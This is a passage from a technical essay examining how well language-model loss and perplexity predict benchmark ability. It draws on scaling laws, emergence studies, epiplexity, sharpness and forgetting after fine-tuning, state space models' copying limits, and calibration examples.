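In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio changes when models are scored by bits per byte on the correct answers instead of by accuracy. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, with both divided by the average score. The switch raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 for GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 for MBPP, a set of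 short programming problems.

Developers often train small models on several candidate datasets to decide which one to use for a large model. Heineman and colleagues found that benchmarks with a higher ratio were more likely to rank the datasets in the same order for small models as for models with a billion parameters (a correlation of 0.79). Papers now commonly report both kinds of loss. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026), for example, gives bits per byte on HellaSwag answers and loss on held-out web text.

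Task loss can also help predict accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, which together used about 1% of the computing needed for two larger ones with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used the small models to estimate how task loss falls as models and datasets grow, and how accuracy rises as task loss falls. They modeled the link between loss and accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which is flat where models guess at random and again near the top. Their predictions for both large models were within 2 points of the actual accuracy on four of the eight benchmarks, and about 4 points off on average across all eight.

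For the 13-billion-parameter model, predicting scores from loss on ordinary web text instead of task loss raised the error on MMLU from 0.7% to 5.0% of the true score, but reduced it from 11.4% to 1.9% on an easy set of science questions. Task loss on the science questions was noisier because it depends on a small number of short answers, while loss on web text is averaged over an enormous number of tokens.

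The two losses share a unit, but they are used to test different claims. The claim that compression measures intelligence is about loss on ordinary text, which nobody wrote as a test. Task loss needs questions with known answers, so it has most of the weaknesses of benchmarks. Somebody has to choose the questions, and a model may have seen them in training.

A lower task loss also doesn't guarantee a better choice of answer. Suppose a model raises the probability of the correct ending from 1% to 4% and that of a wrong ending from 2% to 8%. Its task loss has fallen by 2 bits, but it still picks the wrong ending. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used loss on correct answers as a stand-in for ability, so they showed only that one kind of loss predicts another.

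### What the correlations prove

Loss and benchmark scores both improve with a larger training budget, which makes them correlate, much as shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age. The Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters had losses on web pages of 0.612, 0.581 and 0.527 bits per character, and average knowledge scores of 51.1%, 55.7% and 63.1%. Almost anything that improves with a larger budget would correlate strongly with those scores.

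Loss can still be a useful measure for outsiders, who often do not know how much a developer spent on a model. Similarly, shoe size would be a fair guide to children's reading ability for someone who did not know their ages, but it would not help pick out the best reader in a class of ten-year-olds. Loss adds information beyond the budget only if it can distinguish between models of similar cost.

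Huang and colleagues published every model's results, so anyone can recalculate the correlations within their smallest and largest size classes. The recalculated mathematics figures leave out Qwen, as the original ones did.

| Area | All models | Up to 7 billion parameters | Largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | −0.94 | −0.81 (7 models) | −0.31 (6 models) |
| Coding | −0.94 | −0.95 (11 models) | −0.59 (6 models) |
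| Mathematics | −0.95 | −0.94 (8 models) | −0.88 (5 models) |

Among the small models, the correlations for coding and mathematics are as strong as in the full set, so a wide range of sizes cannot fully explain them. Among the largest models, the correlation for knowledge almost disappears. Their average scores all lie between 61.0% and 63.2%, a range hardly wider than the effect of rewording a prompt. Loss may still be related to knowledge in such models, but these benchmarks are too coarse to show it. With only five or six models in a group, one unusual model can also greatly change the result.

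For the 16 general-purpose models other than Qwen, mathematics scores have a correlation of −0.97 with loss on mathematics papers but only −0.79 with loss on web pages. If the training budget fully explained the link between loss and scores, the choice of text would hardly matter, so something specific to mathematics must be involved.

Loss on mathematics papers and scores on mathematics problems could be linked through mathematical ability or through the training data. A developer who adds more mathematics to the training data will probably get a model that predicts mathematics papers better and also solves more problems. Developers had trained several of the small models in the coding and mathematics groups specifically for those subjects, which helps explain why the correlations there are so strong. The results can't show whether a model that reached the same loss another way, such as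 through a better architecture, would gain as much.

A controlled comparison would use models trained with the same amount of compute. Researchers would vary the architecture while keeping the data fixed, then vary the data while keeping the architecture fixed. They would train each design several times from different random starting points to measure how much scores vary by chance, and choose the benchmarks before seeing any results. They would measure loss on several corpora, including some unlike any of the training data. If the models with lower loss still scored higher, differences in training compute could not explain the relationship.

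*Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) comes close to the fixed-data half of this design. It compares 2.5-billion-parameter models that differ in their attention mechanism, the part of a Transformer that draws information from earlier tokens. Lower loss again went with higher scores on five benchmarks, but less closely than among Huang and colleagues' models. The paper gives the strength of the correlation as 0.786 in one place, but elsewhere it gives 0.786 as the squared correlation, which would make the strength 0.89.

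The best of these models had a loss of 0.719 bits per byte and an average score of 37.9%, while the standard design had 0.723 and 35.3%. The line for knowledge benchmarks in Huang and colleagues' study would predict a difference of only about half a point from a 0.004-bit difference in loss, rather than the 2.6 points observed here. The benchmarks are different, so the slope may be too, but chance could also account for much of the gap.

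## How can a small fall in average loss bring a new ability?

The gap of 0.004 bits per byte between the two attention designs is about half a percent of either model's loss. Such percentages understate the importance of small gaps, because much of a good model's loss is uncertainty that no predictor could remove.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use this test sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Human readers know that "they" means the councilmen. If a question then asks who feared violence, a model that gives each group a probability of 1/2 loses one bit on the answer, and all of it is excess loss. If the next sentence introduces a councilman by name, the model might lose ten bits on the name, but most of that loss is entropy because human readers couldn't guess the name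 either. Arora and Goyal point out that finding how much of the loss on a word is excess requires asking people how predictable the word was.

### How much of the loss can still fall

For a whole corpus, researchers estimate the split by training models of many sizes and fitting a scaling law, which is a formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this law in 2022:

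loss = E + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the constant E is the irreducible entropy. The other two terms add up to the excess loss, one due to the model's limited size and the other to its limited training data. The table assumes, for illustration, that E is 1.7 nats per token.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Excess loss (nats per token) | Total loss (nats per token) |
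|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.25 | 1.95 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.12 | 1.82 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.06 | 1.76 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 0.03 | 1.73 |

Each step multiplies both the parameters and the data by ten, and roughly halves the excess loss. The total loss falls by 6% in the first step and by less than 2% in the last. If a model's mistakes on useful tasks come from its excess loss, the last step could remove as large a share of the remaining mistakes as the first step did.

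The lower rows extend the law far beyond the models used to fit it. E is also only an estimate, and it depends on the tokeniser. It equals the true entropy only if ever larger models, trained on ever more text, would eventually predict as well as possible. Otherwise, E includes the extra loss from patterns that models of this kind can never learn.

### Five hundred decisions in a row

Suppose a task involves 500 decisions and fails if any of them is wrong. If a model gets each decision right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it completes the task 0.7% of the time (0.99^500). If that probability rises to 0.999, it completes the task 61% of the time.

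The loss on each decision has fallen from 0.01005 to 0.00100 nats. If one token in a hundred is such a decision and nothing else changes, the average loss falls by about 0.00009 nats per token, which is less than 1/300 of the last step in the table.

Success changes so much because it depends on the total loss over all the decisions:

probability of success = e^(−total loss on the decisions)

The total loss falls from 5.03 to 0.50 nats, which makes success about 92 times as likely. Averaged over 50,000 tokens, the same decrease is only about 0.00009 nats per token.

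A tiny improvement in loss can therefore matter greatly, but the average can hide it. If the loss on each of the other 99 tokens in every hundred rose by 0.0001 nats, the model's average loss would rise slightly even though its success rate still went from 0.7% to 61%. Another model could lower its average loss by 0.00009 nats per token by predicting commas better and complete no more tasks than before.

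For many real tasks, success would rise less steeply than in the example. If a model's mistakes tend to occur in the same attempts, more attempts succeed than the formula predicts. A model may also correct some of its mistakes. If it corrected half of them, its success rate at 0.99 per decision would already be 8%.

### Why the rarest skills may come last

The arithmetic does not explain why a model would improve at the critical decisions only after the fall in its loss had slowed. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn skills in order, starting with those that help most often.

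They assume that knowledge comes in separate units, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a unit or not. A quantum might be a fact, a grammatical rule or a method of adding numbers. Models learn first the quanta that reduce the loss most, and the frequency with which the kth quantum helps follows a power law:

p(k) ∝ k^(−(α+1))

In the simplest version, each prediction depends on one quantum, and learning it reduces the loss on those predictions from b to a. The excess loss is then b − a times the combined frequency of all the quanta the model has not yet learned. After n quanta, this gives

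loss ≈ a + constant × n^(−α)

which has the same form as a scaling law, a constant plus a power that shrinks. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, loss falls as the same power of the model's size.

With α at 0.4, the hundredth quantum helps 1/631 as often as the first, so learning it reduces the average loss by 1/631 as much. How often a skill helps with prediction is a poor guide to its value to people. Few passages of ordinary text depend on finding a subtle flaw in a proof, so on this theory a model would learn this skill late, and its average loss would barely fall. The last reductions in loss, of hundredths of a nat, may therefore come from learning some of the most valuable abilities, though they will also come from learning plenty of useless trivia.

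Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, a small network was given 100 bits and had to compute whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. As the networks grew or trained for longer, the average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on any single subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. These drops came at different points, generally earlier for the more common subtasks, so averaging hundreds of them produced a smooth curve.

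Evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, a public family of different sizes, on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. This fits the theory only if most predictions depend on many quanta, and the researchers admit that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also found that losses near zero were by far the most common but added little to the average, which came mainly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. The 500 decisions, with losses of 0.01 nats or less, would be among those near-zero losses.

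To look for the quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways. In one group, the tokens continued a sequence of numbers. The theory predicted that the sizes of the groups would follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but tests it only weakly. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) later found that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with the number of training steps.

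### Deriving skills from excess loss

Arora and Goyal take the scaling law as given and ask what a fall in excess loss implies about skills. They assume that understanding a passage requires several skills, drawn at random from a very large set, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood it. They also assume that the model's loss on these questions is within a factor such as 1.1 of its excess loss on ordinary text. Their argument depends heavily on this last assumption, because it links prediction directly to ability.

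Because the skills are mixed at random, a small set of misunderstood passages cannot contain most of the uses of many skills. Suppose each passage needs eight skills and the model misunderstands 10% of passages. The theorem then guarantees that, for each of at least 80% of the skills, no more than about 31% of its uses are in misunderstood passages. If the model misunderstands only 5% of passages, this limit falls to about 16%.

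Each time the excess loss halves, the theorem's guarantee extends to combinations of twice as many skills. After one halving, the model is at least as reliable on pairs of skills as it was on single skills. After another, it is at least that reliable on groups of four.

In one of Arora and Goyal's examples, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at each of 10,000 skills. With 10 trillion tokens, a larger model would be equally good at most combinations of eight skills. There are about 10³² such combinations, so the model could have seen almost none of them in training. On this account, a small fall in loss can bring new abilities because the model can combine skills it already had.

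The guarantee covers most skills, but the one a user needs may be an exception. Arora and Goyal illustrate their theory with one chatbot conversation and leave thorough testing to others. Their theory also predicts gradual improvement. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) instead derives a sudden transition by building advanced skills out of concepts and simpler skills, rather than tying every skill to passages of text. Whether a theory predicts sudden gains therefore depends on how it defines a skill, and only experiments can show which definition suits real models.

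### Thresholds in the loss

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) replaced size with loss, so that an ability is emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss do not.

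"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 12 sets of questions throughout their training. The models had the same design and tokeniser, and trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the training loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, and then rose. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and Chinese. All three models began to improve at about the same loss, although they reached it after different amounts of training. Another 28 smaller models, trained on up to 500 billion tokens, scored close to chance on all four.

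With the scaling law, a loss threshold becomes a size threshold. If the amount of training text is fixed and an ability appears when the loss falls below η, the smallest model that can have it has

N = N₀ × (η − E)^(−1/α)

parameters, where E is now the lowest loss that any model could reach with that much text, and N₀ and α come from the fitted law. As η approaches E, the necessary size grows without limit.

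The figure of 2.2 applies only to that text and tokeniser, so nobody can use it to judge another developer's model. Du and colleagues also found this threshold after the fact, and it does not show where the next threshold will be.

### Real jumps or a choice of metric?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that researchers create apparent jumps by choosing scores that distort steady progress. As in the 500-decision example, if a model gets each of an answer's L tokens right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability about p^L. This is approximate because, as the paper acknowledges, the tokens are not really independent. As p rises smoothly, p^L stays near zero and then rises sharply.

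Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only a completely correct answer counted, the scores seemed to jump. When they instead counted how many tokens had to be changed to correct the answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. Small test sets also contributed to the apparent jumps. A model that succeeds 0.7% of the time will probably fail all 50 questions on a 50-question test and appear to have no ability. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance.

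On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One gave credit for an answer that exactly matched the target, and the other for ranking the correct option first in a multiple-choice question.

Continuous scores can also mislead. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and the Chinese exams with a continuous measure, the probability of the correct answer, and still found the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so that lower is better, did improve before the threshold. But a model that gives each of four options a probability of 1/4 scores 0.75, and the models did no better than that until they reached the threshold. Their scores had improved earlier because they became less confident in wrong answers, without answering more questions correctly.

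*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a different objection. It argues that people often care about the score that jumps, such as whether a program works, and that it is unclear whether anyone could predict that score from the smoother one. Researchers may also choose the smooth score only after seeing the jump. In the 500-decision example, the loss on the decisions would predict success exactly, but only for someone who already knew which tokens were the decisions.

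Another explanation is chance in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. Networks of the same size differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of networks that had learned to add longer numbers and one of networks that mostly failed. Good results first appeared suddenly, at three layers, but the share of successful networks then rose gradually. Someone who trained only one network at each size could therefore see a jump at almost any size, or no jump at all.

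The clusters remained when the researchers scored each network by its highest loss on any token of the answer, so the scoring rule did not cause them. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they partly reset Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, 80 times and retrained each copy on news mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The copies differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so this jump had little to do with knowledge of the subjects.

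Du and colleagues' three large models passed the threshold at about the same loss, which suggests that luck did not determine when each one improved, but three models are too few to rule it out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and inside models during training. The metric argument is strongest for long answers marked right or wrong as a whole, and much weaker for the exam results.

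### Separating structure from noise

Excess loss measures what a model still has to learn, but a model's loss does not show how much it has already learned. Suppose two models, trained on different data, each have a loss of 2 bits per symbol. One trained on random strings of four equally common letters and had almost nothing to learn. The other started at 5 bits on a complicated text and reached 2 by learning thousands of patterns.

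*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, by Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues, defines a measure that distinguishes the two. Among all programs that can predict the data within a time limit, it selects the one that gives the shortest two-part code. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing can extract. The program's expected loss on the data is the time-bounded entropy, the amount that still looks random to that learner. A model's final loss estimates only the time-bounded entropy. The area between the model's training loss curve and its final loss gives a rough estimate of epiplexity, and is the same remainder that researchers obtain from Alice's prequential code.

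To show the difference, the researchers used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are on or off and change by a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps.

| Rule | Loss during training | Structure learned | Remaining randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Does not fall | Almost none | High |
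| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | High | Medium |

The first row determines the last under every rule, so a predictor with unlimited time would have zero loss. Rule 30 looks like pure noise to the models only because they cannot do the calculation. The constant E in a scaling law could include hidden order of this kind, and we could not detect it from the loss curve.

A model can make better predictions with less learned structure. When the researchers let models work through rule 54 one step at a time, those with enough compute appeared to discover the short rule itself. Their predictions improved, and the epiplexity dropped sharply.

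In a test with chess games, one model was trained on the moves followed by the final position, while another was given the position first and had to predict the moves from it. The second task was harder, so that model had a higher loss, but it learned more structure. After further training on new tasks, the two models solved chess puzzles equally well, but the second was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Choosing the model with the lower loss would have been a mistake for that task, though the two losses measured different prediction problems.

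*From Entropy to Epiplexity* also compares kinds of data. With the same computing budget, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small photographs. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was random detail, such as the exact values of pixels. Text's higher epiplexity may help explain why training on it produces such broad abilities, but even in text, structure made up only a tiny fraction of the information.

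Epiplexity cannot simply replace loss as a score for finished models, because it describes a dataset and a computing budget. The quick estimate from the loss curve is also typically several times larger than the estimate from a more rigorous method, although the two usually rank datasets similarly. Outsiders would need the whole training curve, not just the final loss. Even a model that has learned a lot of structure may fail at a particular task, because the structure may be irrelevant to it.

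## When do models with the same loss differ in ability?

The two chess models were solving different prediction problems, so it is not very surprising that their abilities differ. But models with the same loss on the same text can also differ in ability. Loss depends only on the probabilities a model assigns, not on how it computes them, and the method can greatly affect how well the model performs after further training or on a different kind of text.

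### A perfect predictor that transfers badly

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested this with artificial languages, for which the researchers could calculate the lowest possible loss. One language came from a randomly generated grammar, and its lowest possible loss was 3.196. The models learned to fill in a masked word from the words on both sides of it, a variant of next-token prediction. The researchers then froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations to identify hidden symbols in the grammatical structure of each sentence.

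| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The two Transformers had the same design and 235 million parameters each. The researchers trained the second with an added objective meant to hurt its performance on the later tasks without raising its loss. The third "model" outputs the true probability of every word, so no predictor could have a lower loss, but it did worst on both tasks.

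Models with the same loss can differ in ability when they use different methods to make the same predictions. In a language of balanced brackets, for example, a network can fill the gap in "( _" by counting the opening brackets and subtracting the closing ones. It can also combine many random features in a way that happens to give the right answer for balanced strings. Both methods predict the missing bracket perfectly, but only the first is useful if the next task is to count the surplus brackets in strings that don't balance.

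Liu and colleagues prove that, in this bracket language, the counting method is the flattest solution, meaning small changes to the network's parameters raise its loss least. In their experiments, flatter models also transferred better. On a third task from the random grammar, the normally trained Transformer scored 55.7%. The adversarially trained one scored 50.2% and was more than twice as sharp (the opposite of flat). Larger models were also flatter, and did 2.0% to 6.9% better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss.

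These results show that loss cannot fully determine ability, but they give little evidence of how often models with the same loss differ in ability in practice. One of the models was sabotaged, and the effect was clearest when the loss was close to its minimum, which models of real text have not reached.

### Lower loss and more forgetting

With real text, the clearest cases appear after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters and can damage abilities it already had. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving until its training ended at 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the final checkpoint scored 3% worse at following instructions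 and 2% worse on science questions than the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens. Overall, it was about as good as the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

Training on 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed computing budget, and three trillion tokens is about 150 times that amount. Developers do train small models for this long, because they take less computing power to run afterwards. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 94 times the amount that 20 tokens per parameter would give.

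The OLMo checkpoints came from one training run in which the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, was falling. The falling learning rate, rather than the amount of training, could therefore have caused the effect. Springer and colleagues then trained much smaller models, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule, and saw the same pattern. They also added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. Beyond a certain point, this growing sensitivity to noise outweighed the improvement in the base model.

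Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe the damage with an approximation:

increase in loss on the original text ≈ ½ × distance² × curvature

The distance is how far fine-tuning moves the parameters, and the curvature is how sharply the loss bends upwards in that direction. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.00 and a curvature of 10, while model B has a loss of 1.98 and a curvature of 20. If fine-tuning moves both by 0.1, A's loss rises to 2.05 and B's to 2.08, so B falls behind. If fine-tuning moves them by 0.05, B stays ahead, at 2.005 against A's 2.013.

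Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this lowers the loss. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) reports that it also makes the model sharper, meaning that its loss is more sensitive to changes in its weights, and that this increases forgetting later. When Watts and colleagues trained models with 60 million parameters, reducing the rate over the last 20% of training gave the lowest loss, but reducing it over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best results after fine-tuning on code.

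Some of this damage is avoidable. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models and found that smaller learning rates preserved more of their general abilities, even when the models learned the new task equally well. For the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo-2-1B's pretraining, Watts and colleagues used a method that favours flat solutions. The resulting base model had a slightly lower average benchmark score than the standard one (42.9 against 43.2), but it forgot 31% less when fine-tuned on mathematics. The benefit was similar when the model was trained on general instructions, but there was none when it was trained on text about music.

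*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* gives the most direct example of how choosing a model by its loss can lead to the wrong choice. Three of its models had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on the same 210 billion tokens with different amounts of weight decay.

| Weight decay | Pretraining loss | Base model's average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual setting) | 2.609 | 61% |
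| 0.3 | 2.621 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | 56% |

Among the base models, those with lower loss performed better. But after the researchers fine-tuned the models on six sets of reasoning problems, the two with higher loss did better on those problems than the one with the lowest loss, and the model trained with a weight decay of 0.3 did best. Stronger weight decay also generally made it easier for a linear classifier to identify the topic or mood of a text from a model's internal representations. This resembles Liu and colleagues' result, but the researchers have not shown that the difference in representations caused the improvement on the reasoning problems.

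Loss can also keep falling after a model stops learning anything useful for later tasks. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models on molecules written as strings of symbols, then tested them on 36 tasks such as predicting a molecule's properties. Larger models, more data and longer training all reduced the loss. Larger models also usually did better on the tasks, but training on more than 2.7 billion tokens improved task performance little further.

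Training longer was the least reliable way to improve ability by lowering loss. Sagawa and Kojima trained one small model on its data four times over and tested a linear classifier on its representations during training. On 26 of the 36 tasks, the classifier tended to get worse as the loss fell. The loss landscape around the model's weights kept getting flatter while performance levelled off or declined, so flatness cannot simply replace loss as the measure. The model learned to fill in masked symbols, and next-token models may behave differently.

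When loss and ability seem unrelated, the test may also be too insensitive to show a link. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) compared models of 16 million parameters whose perplexities ranged from 89 to 384. After full fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, they all scored between 50 and 53.1. Models that started fine-tuning from random parameters, with no pretraining, scored in the same range, so these results can't show whether loss matters.

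### Memory of a fixed size

A Transformer keeps a record of every token it has read, so its memory grows with the text. Mamba and other state space models compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size. They therefore need less compute on long inputs, but the fixed size limits how much of the text they can repeat.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove this limit by counting. Suppose a model must read a random string of L tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of D, and then write it out again. There are D^L possible strings. If the memory holds b bits, it has only 2^b possible states, and each state leads to one output. The model can therefore copy at most 2^b of the strings correctly, so

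probability of a correct copy ≤ 2^b ÷ D^L

A memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits, enough for about 2,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Every token beyond that divides the best possible success rate at copying a random string by 50,000. A small Transformer can copy far longer strings because it can search the input for the last few tokens it wrote and then write the token that follows them. This method fails only if the same run of tokens occurs twice in the input.

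To see whether this affects real models, Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with the Pythia models, which are Transformers. Both families used the same tokeniser and were trained on The Pile. At a given size, the Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity. The researchers gave each model a list of invented names and phone numbers and asked for one person's number. When the list had at least 70 entries, the smallest Transformer (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion).

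The counting argument does not fully explain the gap. In a related test, the larger Mamba models failed to copy passages that their memories could in principle have held. They had apparently not learned to store the text in a form they could repeat. In an experiment with models of about 160 million parameters, transformers also learned to copy from about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba needed.

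The order of the input matters too. In another experiment with small models, Mamba did well on strings longer than any in its training if the input specified what to look for before giving the string, because it could discard everything else. When the request came after the string, Mamba had to store the whole string, and it did poorly on longer ones. On questions about ordinary paragraphs, the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba matched the Transformer of the same size on short ones but fell behind as they got longer.

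Mayilvahanan and colleagues found little difference between Mamba and Llama models trained on the same data, but they did not test recall from long inputs. A comparison of architectures by loss and ordinary benchmarks can easily miss a weakness in such recall.

Jelassi and colleagues recommend hybrid models, which add an attention-like mechanism to a state space model so that it can retrieve earlier text. The counting limit does not apply to a hybrid that keeps a record of every token, because its memory grows with the input. Such a hybrid could copy accurately, but it may not learn to, and a low average loss would not show whether it had. A developer would have to test recall directly, on inputs of the length that users need.

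### Long texts

Transformers can have a low loss on a long text without making good use of it. Most words in a long document can be predicted from the few sentences before them, so failures on the few words that depend on distant text barely raise the average loss.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models had low perplexity but couldn't reliably retrieve information. In one, perplexity stayed low even when the models had no way to reach the relevant information. In others, models had low perplexity on whole documents but often failed to find facts in the middle of them. Lizhe Fang and colleagues (2025) attributed the problem to averaging over all tokens and proposed LongPPL, a version of perplexity calculated on far fewer tokens. This should make failures of long-range recall easier to see, but it requires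 a way to identify the tokens that matter.

### A wrong answer with almost no loss

Veličković and colleagues also prove that a Transformer can make a mistake that hardly affects its perplexity. Their theorem is about copying strings of bits, with the model always writing the bit it considers more likely. Suppose there is an endless string, such as one made up entirely of zeros, and the model correctly copies the first n bits of it for every n. Suppose also that it always gives the correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than 1/2. Then, for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large length N, there is a string of N bits that the model copies wrongly with

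log-perplexity < −ln(1 − γ) + ε

The first term on the right is an upper bound on the model's log-perplexity on the strings it copies correctly. If the model is certain of every bit, γ is zero, and its log-perplexity on the wrong copies approaches zero as they get longer.

The proof relies on an earlier result that, in Transformers of this kind, changing a small enough fraction of the input barely changes the output probabilities. One flipped bit is a tiny fraction of a long string of zeros, so the model keeps writing zeros and gets that bit wrong. This causes a large loss at one position, but averaging over N positions makes it negligible.

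Suppose the model gives every 0 a probability of 0.999 and the single 1 a probability of 0.001. On a string of 1,000 bits, its average loss is 0.0079 nats, a perplexity of 1.008. On 100,000 bits, the loss is 0.00107 nats, only slightly more than the 0.00100 for a string of zeros that the model copies perfectly.

The theorem applies to decoder-only Transformers, the usual design for language models, if their method of marking token positions meets a technical condition, as most common methods do. The theorem also requires the model's probabilities to stay above a fixed minimum. Veličković and colleagues calculate perplexity while the model continues from its own output, whereas published losses are calculated with the model given the correct preceding text. The two calculations agree if the flipped bit is the last one.

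The researchers checked the result with a small Transformer and with Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, using strings of 0s with and without a 1 at the end. As the strings grew longer, the two perplexities moved closer together, while the chance of copying the final 1 correctly fell sharply. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

In practice, the theorem is more a warning about averages than a reason to distrust loss. It guarantees that a misleading string exists, but it doesn't show that such strings are common, and it doesn't compare two models. The mistake still shows up in the total loss. In the example, the wrong bit adds about 7 nats however long the string is, so a compressor would need about 10 more bits.

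### Confidence without accuracy

The paper's other argument works even for a single answer. Imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, 1 − γ, which is its confidence. If its accuracy is a, its loss is

−a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

Different combinations of accuracy and confidence can give the same loss. On a graph of accuracy against confidence, these combinations form an iso-perplexity curve. A change in confidence can therefore lower the loss even if accuracy falls, as in these three invented models.

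| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss (nats) | Loss if confidence matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.60 | 0.592 | 0.500 |
| B | 75% | 0.75 | **0.562** | 0.562 |
| C | **85%** | 0.99 | 0.699 | **0.423** |

Loss ranks the models in the reverse order of their accuracy. B has lower loss than A because A is less confident than it should be. C is the most accurate but has the highest loss, because it gives the right answer a probability of only 0.01 whenever it is wrong.

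Whether this is a fault depends on the use. C is the best choice for someone who only wants the most likely answer, but its probabilities are unreliable, since it assigns 99% to its answers and is wrong 15% of the time. The last column shows that the problem is calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. Rescaling each model's confidence would put the three in the right order.

Training a model to reduce its loss pushes its confidence to match its accuracy on text like its training data, so large mismatches between the two are more likely on unfamiliar text. Veličković and colleagues tested this with a small Transformer that learned to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contained an odd number of ones. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of familiar lengths, checkpoints with lower loss tended to be more accurate (the correlation between loss and accuracy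 was −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was +0.31, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses.

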